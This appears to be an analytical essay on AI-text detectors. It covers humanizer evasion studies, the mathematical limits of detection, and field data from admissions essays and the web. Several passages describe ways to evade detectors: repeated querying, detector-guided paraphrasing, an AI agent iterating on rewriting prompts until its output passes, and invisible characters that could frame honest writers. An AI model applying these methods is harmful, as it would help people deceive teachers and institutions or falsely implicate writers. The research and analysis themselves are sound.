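Karr and colleagues conclude that people who edit honestly run a higher risk of punishment than people who evade detection with a humanizer. The figures support this for these tools, but the labels are only proxies for who wrote the text. In the last row, every version Gemini produced counts as machine-made, even where Gemini had only polished a scientist's abstract. Many people would therefore call some of the "missed" machine texts human.

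The polishing was also heavier than "light editing" suggests. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. Smaller edits can still get a text flagged. In a collection of student essays that Rajendhran and colleagues used, Pangram 4 flagged 55% after a model had made minor corrections and 94% after a model had rewritten them.

Some of the scientists whose 2023–2025 abstracts were flagged may have used AI, so those flags are not necessarily false positives. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged none of the older abstracts in either field, so the way theologians write probably does not explain the difference by itself.

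Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged the published versions over four times as often as the machine-written versions that had been run through a humanizer. If everyone who cheated used this humanizer and everyone else wrote like these scientists, a flagged text would be less likely than an unflagged one to be the work of a cheat.

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts were still scientifically correct. They also tested published abstracts rather than student essays, and used only one humanizer at one setting.

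### Humanized text that Pangram caught

Two months later, Rajendhran and colleagues reported that Pangram 4 caught about 94% of texts that another humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten. It flagged none of about 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT's release. They also tested it on other collections, including the older abstracts from Karr's study. The table compares Pangram 4 with EditLens, the strongest existing open detector they tested.

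| Material | Pangram 4, before | Pangram 4, after humanizing | EditLens, before | EditLens, after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, news, reviews, blogs and résumés (StealthGPT) | 99.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| News, essays, fiction and papers (several humanizers) | 100% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 71.0% |
| Peer reviews | 98.1% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 0% |
| Karr's abstracts from 2013–2015 | 96.4% | 9.0% | 69.4% | 0.4% |

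Pangram 4 is newer than the version Karr and colleagues used, but this cannot explain most of the difference, because Pangram 4 flagged only 9% of their humanized abstracts (last row). The number of texts in that row suggests that it includes humanized copies of the published abstracts as well as the machine versions. Even if every flagged text was a machine version, Pangram 4 caught only about 12% of the machine versions.

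Text length probably explains some of the remaining difference. Pangram 4 caught 99.9% of the StealthGPT rewrites with at least 500 words and 85% of the shorter ones, and nearly all the abstracts had fewer than 500 words. But 85% is far above 9%, so the humanizer or the type of writing must matter too. Pangram's developers may have trained it on text that resembled StealthGPT's output more than Undetectable AI's, though neither study establishes this.

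The ranking of the two humanizers also varies between studies. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used data from a public leaderboard that runs humanizers' output through seven commercial detectors. In October 2026 the detectors gave Undetectable AI's rewrites an average 13% probability of being human, the lowest of 11 tools, while StealthGPT's rewrites averaged 60%. Undetectable AI had evaded Pangram and GPTZero almost completely in another study. The results may differ because the studies used different settings, software versions or source texts.

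Pangram has a commercial interest in the results of both studies. The company gave Rajendhran and colleagues research credits, IdeaLens was trained on its labels, and one of the researchers, Jenna Russell, co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4. Karr and colleagues also used Pangram's software with the company's help, but they published results much less favorable to Pangram.

A detector that misses most machine-made text can still be right about most of the texts it flags. Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, which suggests that its false-positive rate on similar text is below about 0.03%. If 100 of 10,000 texts were machine-made and humanized, and Pangram 4 caught 9% of them, it would flag nine machine texts and at most about three human ones. About three-quarters of its flags would be right, but a text that passed would be almost as likely to be machine-made as before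 the test. This calculation assumes that the human texts resemble the 2019 pages. It would not hold if many honest writers had used a model to polish their work.

### Altering human text

Most evasion tests alter machine text and compare it with untouched human writing. Shill and Nandi made the same changes to both kinds of text. They set the nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human text and kept those thresholds throughout.

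Invisible characters, which change what the software reads but not what a person sees, caused the most false positives. A detector based on average word probability flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in another. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively.

An ordinary evasion test, which alters only the machine text, would have shown an improvement in detection. When the researchers compared altered machine text with untouched human text from the first collection, the word-probability detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When they altered both, it was only 0.576. The detector was reacting to the altered characters rather than to who wrote the text.

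Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered human and machine text better when it used a larger language model. But with the larger model, it also flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents in the first collection as machine-written, compared with 2% with the smaller model.

The danger to an honest writer is smaller than these rates suggest, because the researchers inserted so many invisible characters that no three original characters remained in a row. Ordinary copying and pasting is very unlikely to do that. Software can also remove the invisible characters before scoring, which lowered the first detector's false-positive rate from 98% back to 1%. If a vendor skips this step, though, anyone could frame a writer by tampering with a file.

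Translation is a more realistic source of false positives. In Shill and Nandi's test, RADAR wrongly flagged 37% of human documents that software had translated into another language and back. In a similar test, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged only about 0.1% of nearly 1,500 human peer reviews that a model had translated. A university where many students translate their drafts would need to test its detector on translated work.

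### Humanizers and facts

A humanized essay is of little use to a student if the humanizer has ruined its contents. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and phrases in quotation marks survived in the leaderboard's October 2026 round, in which 11 commercial humanizers each rewrote 33 machine-written texts. Twenty of the 33 texts contained details that the researchers' program could check.

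Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts. Most changes were to quoted phrases, and many of those were harmless, since only six of the 15 phrases were statements by named people. The others included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion. When Wang and colleagues counted only numbers and names, ten of the 11 humanizers still altered at least one of them in 20% or more of the texts that contained any.

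Twenty texts are too few to rank the humanizers reliably, and AI systems rather than people checked the program's accuracy. In the stricter of two checks, 84% of the changes the program reported were real. The researchers found no clear evidence that humanizers must make texts less accurate to evade detectors. Undetectable AI's output was the easiest to detect, yet the tool still altered details in 11 of the 20 texts. A free humanizer kept at least 97% of numbers and names in a separate set of American government texts.

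Altered details resemble the small mistakes that gave away some forgers. A teacher can check a quotation against its source without a detector and, if it is wrong, ask the student where it came from. A wrong date does not prove that a student used a humanizer, because students get dates wrong too.

### Changing leads and access to the detector

The success of rewriting has varied over time, and it usually depends on the specific tool and detector. The paraphraser DIPPER defeated DetectGPT in 2023, but Pangram 4 caught 95% of DIPPER's paraphrases of machine-written student essays in tests by Rajendhran and colleagues. By then evaders had better tools, including a paraphraser cited by Shill and Nandi that was trained specifically for evasion. It reduced average detection to 0.1% when detectors flagged 1% of human text.

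New kinds of detector can recover some of the accuracy lost to rewriting. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, who had written each text in a set. Jev separated human originals from humanized rewrites with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.654 for Binoculars. But at a threshold of 0.5 it also labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-made, so it would need a much stricter threshold before anyone could use it on students.

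Commercial detectors now have an advantage over people who submit machine text unchanged or run it once through a familiar paraphraser. The evidence doesn't show the same advantage over people who can repeatedly test their text on the detector. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once, and Karr and colleagues ran their humanizer without access to the detectors' scores, so their results may understate what a determined evader could achieve.

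Someone trying to evade a detector can use its score alone to choose among drafts. Suppose the detector catches 94% of humanized texts and someone makes 20 versions of an essay. If each version had an independent 6% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Versions of the same essay are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the detection rate for a single version still doesn't show how likely the detector is to catch someone who can keep trying.

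More access to the detector helps an evader further. Perrone and Romano describe earlier research in which researchers trained a paraphraser using either a detector's internal calculations or a copy of the detector they had built by querying it. The paraphraser evaded commercial detectors. Wang and colleagues report that paraphrasing guided by a detector can evade even detectors designed to resist it, while ordinary paraphrasing sometimes makes text easier to detect.

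Practicing against a detector helps a student less if the university uses a different one or the vendor updates the software before the student submits the essay. A vendor can also limit how many texts a user may check. Keeping the detector entirely private would make practice even harder, but then accused students and outside researchers could not test it.

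## Mathematical theory: the limits on any text-only detector

Pangram 4 flagged only 9% of one set of humanized abstracts. It may have missed evidence in the wording, or the wording may have contained too little evidence for any software to identify them. Experiments on existing detectors can't distinguish these explanations, because a better detector might succeed where they failed. Probability theory gives a limit that applies to every detector that sees only the text, including ones nobody has built yet. The limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, which is much harder to establish.

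### The lowest possible error

Imagine a world with only four possible essays. The table gives invented probabilities that a person or a machine would write each one.

| Essay | Probability if a person writes | Probability if a machine writes | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose that half of all essays are machine-made and that a detector has every number in the table. Its best strategy is to name the more likely source of each essay, so it labels A and B human and C and D machine-made. It is never wrong about A or D, but it is wrong about B whenever a machine wrote it and about C whenever a person did. Each essay adds half of its smaller probability to the average error, for a total of half of 0.4, or 20%. Any other rule would do worse, because naming the less likely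 source adds half of the larger probability instead.

The 0.4 is the overlap between the two distributions. The total variation distance (TV) is the rest, here 0.6:

**TV = 1 − overlap**

**lowest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)**

Schnell derives the same result for the set of all possible essays. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0, even the best detector does no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means there is no text that both a person and a machine might write.

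TV is also the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. In the example, the best rule catches 80% of machine essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 0.6. For any detector at any threshold:

**detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV**

A cautious university could flag only essay D. It would catch half of the machine essays and never accuse an honest student. When human and machine text overlap, a detector can avoid false accusations only by missing some machine text.

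### Better models and longer texts

Sadasivan and colleagues used this distance to argue that detection will get harder as models improve. They proved that the AUROC of any detector is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. The table shows the detector performance that this bound and the two formulas above allow.

| TV | Lowest average error | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
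|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.994 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | over 0.999 | 100% |

If the distributions of human and machine text overlap by more than 11%, no detector can catch 90% of machine text while flagging only 1% of human text. Sadasivan and colleagues openly assume that more advanced models will imitate human writing more closely. If so, the best possible detector will get worse with each generation of models.

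Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this conclusion is too pessimistic when a detector can see more text. If the same source in the four-essay world writes two essays independently, the lowest possible error falls from 20% to 10%, and with three essays it falls to 4.4%.

The same thing happens, more slowly, when the sources are very similar. Suppose that people use a phrase in 45% of their texts, a machine uses it in 55%, and the two differ in no other way. TV is then 0.1, and a verdict on a single text is wrong 45% of the time. A detector that counts the phrase across 100 independent texts from one source is wrong about 16% of the time, and across 400 texts about 2%. With enough samples, a detector can find any difference that remains, but Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number needed grows roughly as 1/TV²,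 so halving TV quadruples the number.

In tests on real text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages.

The two arguments are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues hold the amount of text fixed while the distance shrinks, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues hold the distance fixed while the amount of text grows. Together they imply that a detector needs more text as imitation improves, and whether it can get enough depends on the situation.

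### One essay is not many samples

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. An investigator can collect hundreds of its posts and reasonably assume that one source wrote them all. A teacher usually has one essay of a fixed length. Collecting more essays from the same student helps only if they were all written or generated in the same way. If the student used a model for one essay in ten, pooling the ten would mostly dilute the evidence.

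Sentences in an essay depend on each other, so counting each one as a separate sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that people write 40% of their essays in a polished register and the rest in a plain one, that a machine writes 90% of its essays in the polished register, and that nothing else distinguishes them. If the first paragraph reveals the register, later paragraphs add no information, and the lowest possible error stays at 25% however long the essay is.

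Real essays are less extreme, and later paragraphs usually add something. Schnell points out that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but that the formula for the lowest error does not guarantee that the error approaches zero. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) make the same point about word counts in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, noting that the TV formula holds for whole documents but does not make the words in one document independent samples.

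Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences. The number of sentences needed for detection rises with the size of each group of related sentences and with how strongly they depend on each other. If a whole essay forms one tightly connected group, the number needed can grow as fast as the essay does, so more text is no longer guaranteed to be enough eventually. Their reply is therefore strong for bots but weaker for a 500-word assignment.

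### No single human distribution

Both arguments treat human writing as one distribution, which Schnell considers unrealistic. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, examines how variation among writers affects detection at universities, where assessors usually do not know how a student normally writes. Some students may write much more like a machine than others, which would be a problem for detectors even if models stopped improving.

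His first bound concerns the average student. Suppose that a share *s* of students write within a distance *d* of machine output. For each of them, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most *d*. The other students can at best have a false-positive rate of zero. Averaged over all students writing honestly:

**average false-positive rate ≥ s × (detection rate − d)**

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of machine output and the detector catches 80% of machine text. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, which is at least 7.5% of all honest work. If 10,000 students each handed in one honest essay, it would flag at least 750 essays.

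The second bound applies if a university wants to protect every student individually:

**detection rate ≤ highest false-positive rate allowed for any student + distance from machine output to the nearest student**

If the university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to machine text is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text. This standard is very demanding because one student with formulaic prose sets the limit for the whole university. In practice, nobody could check that a detector meets it, since that would require a large sample of every student's honest writing.

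Guaranteeing a low average false-positive rate is much easier. Mandap and colleagues describe methods that compare a new document's score with the scores of known human documents. In the simplest version, a university collects 99 human essays and flags a new one only if it scores higher than all of them. If the new essay is human-written and comes from the same population, the chance of a flag is at most 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, the university needs 999 essays. The method requires no knowledge of machine writing, but it doesn't guarantee how much machine text the detector will catch, or a low false-positive rate for any particular student or group.

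Garland's third bound applies the same reasoning to groups, such as students in one degree programme. A group's average false-positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and machine output. Pooled writing can be closer to a machine's than any individual's is. Suppose a machine writes essays X and Y equally often, one student always writes X, and another always writes Y. Their pooled writing matches the machine's exactly, though each student is at a distance of 0.5. A detector that isn't told who submitted an essay can do no better than chance. A detector given the student's identity and habits could do better, because if the first student submitted Y, a machine must have written it.

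The overlap between student and machine writing also depends on the assignment. Garland expects more overlap when everyone has to summarise the same article in 500 words, because the task leaves both students and machines little choice, and less when students write about their own experience.

### How large is the overlap?

Garland says that nobody has measured the overlap and that his numbers only illustrate the bound. He still considers them plausible, partly because the seven detectors tested in 2023 wrongly flagged so many essays by non-native speakers. That is weak evidence, since a poor detector can flag human text that a better one would not. He also treats the distance between pooled human and machine text as an upper limit on the distance for the overlapping students, but the example of X and Y shows that a small pooled distance does not mean that any individual student's writing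 is close to machine text.

A good detector's results provide better evidence, because its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is a lower limit on TV. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English documents known to be human. TV must therefore be at least about 0.97 for those collections. If 10% of the human documents had come from writers within 0.05 of machine output, Garland's first bound implies that Pangram would have flagged about 890 of them. Because it flagged none, such writers can have produced at most about one document in 3,000, allowing for chance.

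So Garland's theorem is correct, but his example is far from what this test found. Writers with little or no work in the collections could still produce text that overlaps heavily with machine text, and the researchers left out all non-English text because they suspected that some of it was machine-translated. When they ran Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, it flagged 0.5%, compared with 0.01% of the older documents. Nobody can verify who wrote the recent articles, so some of those flags may be correct. The test also used machine text that nobody had altered to evade detection.

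### Are models converging on human prose?

Sadasivan and colleagues had limited evidence for their assumption. They trained small networks on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the source. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each word's group. The estimated distance fell as the model grew, but the grouping hides most differences in wording, so the real distances may have been much larger.

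GPT-2 was also a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text. The models behind today's chatbots go through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. This rewards them for being helpful and clear rather than for writing like the general public.

Post-training seems to account for much of what detectors pick up. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' text and 98.5% of the post-trained models' text, while GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. They also measured how much of each text appeared word for word in a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five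 genres, human text overlapped most with the collection, followed by base-model text and then post-trained text.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two other model pairs. When Llama-3-8B continued a human sentence, Pangram put the average probability of human authorship at 98.8% for the base version and 17.1% for the post-trained version. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that the latest Pangram also flags text from larger base models less often than text from smaller ones, as Sadasivan's assumption would predict for models without post-training.

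These results don't prove that base-model text is close to human writing, because a low detection rate for one detector sets no upper limit on TV. Pangram and GPTZero may have had too little base-model text in their training data, and a detector trained on it might easily separate it from human prose.

Several studies suggest that the models people actually use have kept a recognisable style, or developed a stronger one:

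- *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news writing by two generations of models with opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*. The newer, post-trained models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than either the journalists or the earlier base models.
- Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT adapts to different kinds of writing but varies less between them than people do, and prefers nouns to verbs.
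- Desai and colleagues showed that two leading models could name the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If those companies' models all wrote just like people, nobody could tell them apart.

Some evidence points the other way. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured style when models continued human texts. Most models shifted the style in similar directions, but some stayed very close to the original. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which draws on the same benchmark, reports that base models generally did better than post-trained ones and that there is no single "AI language". These comparisons cover broad features of style, so a text that matches on all of them could still differ in other detectable ways.

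The assumption looks plausible for base models and mostly wrong so far for chatbots. But chatbots' style results from how companies choose to train them, and a company that wanted more natural prose could train for it.

Human writing also changes. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that it moved closer to the patterns of language models in early 2023 and began to diverge from them in late 2023, perhaps because people started avoiding phrases associated with AI. Some of the early shift may come from machine text that people had posted as their own.

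Even ordinary change in human writing can cause false positives. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that a detector trained on scientific abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The increase comes from outdated training data rather than overlap between human and machine text, so newer data would help. But verified human writing from after 2022 is expensive, since developers may have to pay people to write it and make sure they do not use a model.

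### Can an evader reach the overlap?

In the four-essay world, a student who generates several drafts and always submits essay B will get past a detector that flags C and D. If the detector's developers notice and start flagging B, they will catch every such student but also wrongly flag 30% of honest writers. The student has beaten one detector without making machine text indistinguishable from human text.

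Ren and colleagues found something similar with real text. They had an AI agent repeatedly revise its rewriting instructions until the output got past a detector. Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts fell from 96% to 27%. Their checks suggested that the rewriting generally preserved the content.

They then tried a detector that retrains itself on each new batch of submissions, without being told which are machine-made. After three rounds of evasion, it caught 99% of the machine sentences, while a conventional detector retrained between rounds caught 49%. The rewritten text therefore still overlapped little with human text. The published accuracy implies that the adaptive detector wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, which puts TV at roughly 0.89 or more even for single sentences. That false-positive rate is still far too high for accusing anyone.

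A model trained to imitate one person might get closer. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models on the style of particular authors, and Pangram detected only 3% of the output. That figure alone doesn't show whether a detector trained on such imitations would catch them.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculated how much editing would make detection impossible. (This is a different Chakraborty.) Their theorem allows for many kinds of human writer and compares the machine with the most similar one. Suppose the machine chooses "however" and "but" equally often at some point in a sentence, while the most similar person chooses "however" 40% of the time and "but" 60%. Replacing a random 20% of the machine's choices with "but" leaves 40% "however" and 60% "but", matching the person. If the two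 differ no more than this anywhere else, editing at a rate of 20% can make them identical, and no amount of text will separate them. Below that rate, detection errors shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

The theorem thus covers both sides of the 2023 debate and gives an exact boundary between them. It relies on the strong assumptions that each word depends only on a fixed number of earlier words and that the ideal detector knows the range of human writers and the amount of editing. The boundary is also a poor guide to how much work an editor would need to do, because one word that a machine hugely overuses can push the boundary close to 100%, even though the editor could just delete that word.

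The proof did suggest a practical improvement. A few very surprising words can outweigh the evidence from the rest of a text, so Li and colleagues limited how much any one word could count towards human authorship. When they tested machine text with 20% randomly replaced by human text, this limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a target false-positive rate of 5%.

Evading detection does not seem to reduce a text's quality much. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased text repeatedly with Llama 2, an older chatbot model, raters gave 92% of the first-round rewrites and 80% of the fifth-round rewrites at least four points out of five for preserving content. Newer models would probably do better. For a student, the theoretical overlap may matter less than how many other people use the same rewriting method. Ren's adaptive detector works because a batch contains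 many texts rewritten in the same way. If only one student uses a particular set of rewriting instructions, the detector has a single example to learn from.

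## Field observation: detectors in universities, admissions and publishing

An admissions officer who runs a detector on this year's essays can count the flags but usually cannot find out how many are right. Researchers can still estimate the share of machine-made texts by comparing the flag rate on recent writing with the false-positive rate on similar writing from before ChatGPT:

**machine-made share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

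If a detector flags 2% of old texts, 80% of machine text and 30% of recent texts, then about 36% of the recent texts are machine-made, because (30 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) is about 0.36. The 80% figure has to come from separate tests on machine text.

Old published texts can give misleading results when used to test detectors. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. A possible explanation, from the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), is that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. Published work can therefore make a perplexity-based detector look less accurate than it would be on new writing. It could make a trained classifier look more accurate than it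 would be on new writing, if the developers used the same old texts as examples of human writing. Private documents such as application essays should largely avoid both problems.

### Admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examines 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each included at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the paper treats essays from the first three years as human-written. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

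| Year | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | Pangram, "AI" | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 65.9% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

At the strict settings, the average false-positive rate per applicant was 0.8% for GPTZero and 0.3% for Pangram. The rates per essay were lower, between 0.1% and 0.3% for GPTZero and at most 0.1% for Pangram. The rates per applicant were higher because each applicant had about five essays checked. The risk of a false flag also accumulates over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest assignments and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 of them has a 33% chance of at least one false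 flag.

Pangram's "mixed" verdicts rose from 2021 to 2022 by more than chance would easily explain. Some applicants may already have been using older AI writing tools, so some of the flags on the early essays may have been correct.

By 2025, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays and 56.1% of applicants at its strict setting. Pangram flagged 45.9% of applicants, and false positives are far too rare to explain the gap. GPTZero must have detected more machine text or classified more heavily edited essays as "AI". Under the formula, the estimated share of machine-written essays depends heavily on GPTZero's detection rate, which is unknown. The 2025 share is about 30% if GPTZero detected 97% of machine-written essays, but about 49% if it detected only 60%. The study therefore gives a fairly firm minimum for AI use, provided that honest applicants still write much as they did before 2023.

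GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones as using AI in 2025. The researchers checked the older essays for bias against non-native writers, which could also explain the gap, and found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission to the programme, but applicants with flagged essays also differed in other ways. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 measures, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters, the difference shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. It grew to 2.6 points per essay when they also adjusted for writing quality, which AI had generally improved. The estimate for 2023 alone could be due to chance, and applicants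 may have differed in ways the files did not record. The researchers excluded 2025 from this analysis because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

The programme didn't run detectors on applications, so any penalty came from the readers. To see whether readers could recognise machine writing, the researchers asked five admissions staff to rate up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. The staff's ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, which measures agreement with GPTZero rather than accuracy.

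Staff gave lower marks to essays they believed were machine-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. GPTZero's label made no detectable difference to the marks. Of the essays that staff thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. An honest applicant whose writing seems machine-made to staff can therefore lose marks without being accused, and so have no chance to respond.

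### The public web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a much larger sample and a less accurate detector. It took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in the public web archive Common Crawl, dated January 2019 to August 2026. It ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars, which compares two models' predictions, on pages containing English. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as the control and included 1.77 million pages with English text.

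The researchers had set both detectors to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections. On the old web pages, the open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of those entirely in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates rather than prose. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This is good evidence that the open version's flags were mistakes rather than detections of early machine text.

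The researchers then tested whether the two detectors' errors were independent. If they are, the likelihood ratios of two flags can be multiplied, as the ratios for separate words were in the Federalist study. On the 1.77 million human-written control pages, independent errors would have produced 5,422 pages flagged by both detectors. The actual number was 5,278, about 0.3% of the pages, so the errors were almost exactly independent.

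Even an independent second flag is useful only if the detector flags machine text more often than human text. The researchers estimated that on web pages Binoculars flagged both at nearly the same rate, so its flag added almost no evidence. The two detectors may also not be independent on essays, where a stiff, formal style could mislead both at once.

The detectors tended somewhat to miss the same texts (a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark), which probably made the final estimates slightly too low. The misses of Pangram 4 and the open version overlapped more (0.43), so the researchers left Pangram 4 out of the calculation to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A teacher double-counts evidence in a similar way by taking a second clean result from the same company's software as confirmation that a student wrote an essay.

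After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

| Kind of page | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
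| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites with the fewest important links | 27.5% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |

The gap between commercial and government pages narrowed only slightly, to 26.4% versus 7.5%, when the researchers compared pages of similar language, length and prominence. The figure for non-English pages is rougher because it depends on a single detection rate of 36%, measured on text from 2023 models in a few languages. For comparison, the newspaper study that compared Pangram with GPTZero found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers.

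### From a share to a person

The web study's detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages, but its estimates were still usable because the researchers could subtract the errors from the total. If people wrote 1,000 pages and the detector flagged 45, the correction would remove 45 from the count without identifying which pages they were. The correction doesn't help someone checking a single page, because it can't show whether the result for that page is wrong.

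How often that flag is right also depends on the kind of page. The open version of Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text on benchmarks, so with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. Given the estimated shares in the table, and with the simplifying assumption that error rates are the same on both kinds of page, a flag would be right about 87% of the time on a .com page but only about half the time on a .gov page. On a page that mixes English with another language, the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5, and a flag would be wrong more often than right.

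The admissions study suggests that detectors can be useful for judging individuals. Its margins of error imply about 1,100 applicants in 2025. GPTZero flagged roughly 600 of them, and at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, only about four of those flags would be wrong. Over 99% would be right, because the detector was accurate and AI use was so common. Four errors would also barely change the estimated rate of AI use.

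But nobody can tell which four applicants they are, and they are probably not a random selection, since the people most at risk are those whose natural style is closest to a model's. The 0.8% also comes from people who wrote before chatbots existed, so it is little guide to someone who now writes an essay and lets software tidy it. The programme banned AI outright, so a correct flag was at least close to proof of a violation.

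Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, draws a similar distinction. He told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably a solid tool at scale, for example to find out how much of a newsroom's output is machine-made, but that he is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. He also produced 588 machine texts that targeted Pangram's weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. He thinks detection companies depend on institutions that pay to use the software for important decisions, which he considers its worst use.

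### Turnitin's advice and what schools do

Turnitin tells customers that its detector can misidentify text and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Turnitin now shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%.

In 2023 Turnitin ran its detector on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT and reported that it wrongly scored under 1% of them as more than 20% AI, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). In the detector's first six weeks, 3.5% of 38 million submissions scored at least 80% AI, according to the headline of Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). In July 2026 Turnitin reported that more than half of Australian university assignments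 contained AI writing and that 10% of the submissions scored above 80%. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) notes that a high score may reflect AI use that the student had disclosed. The 2023 and 2026 figures cover different countries and versions of the software, so they do not measure growth precisely.

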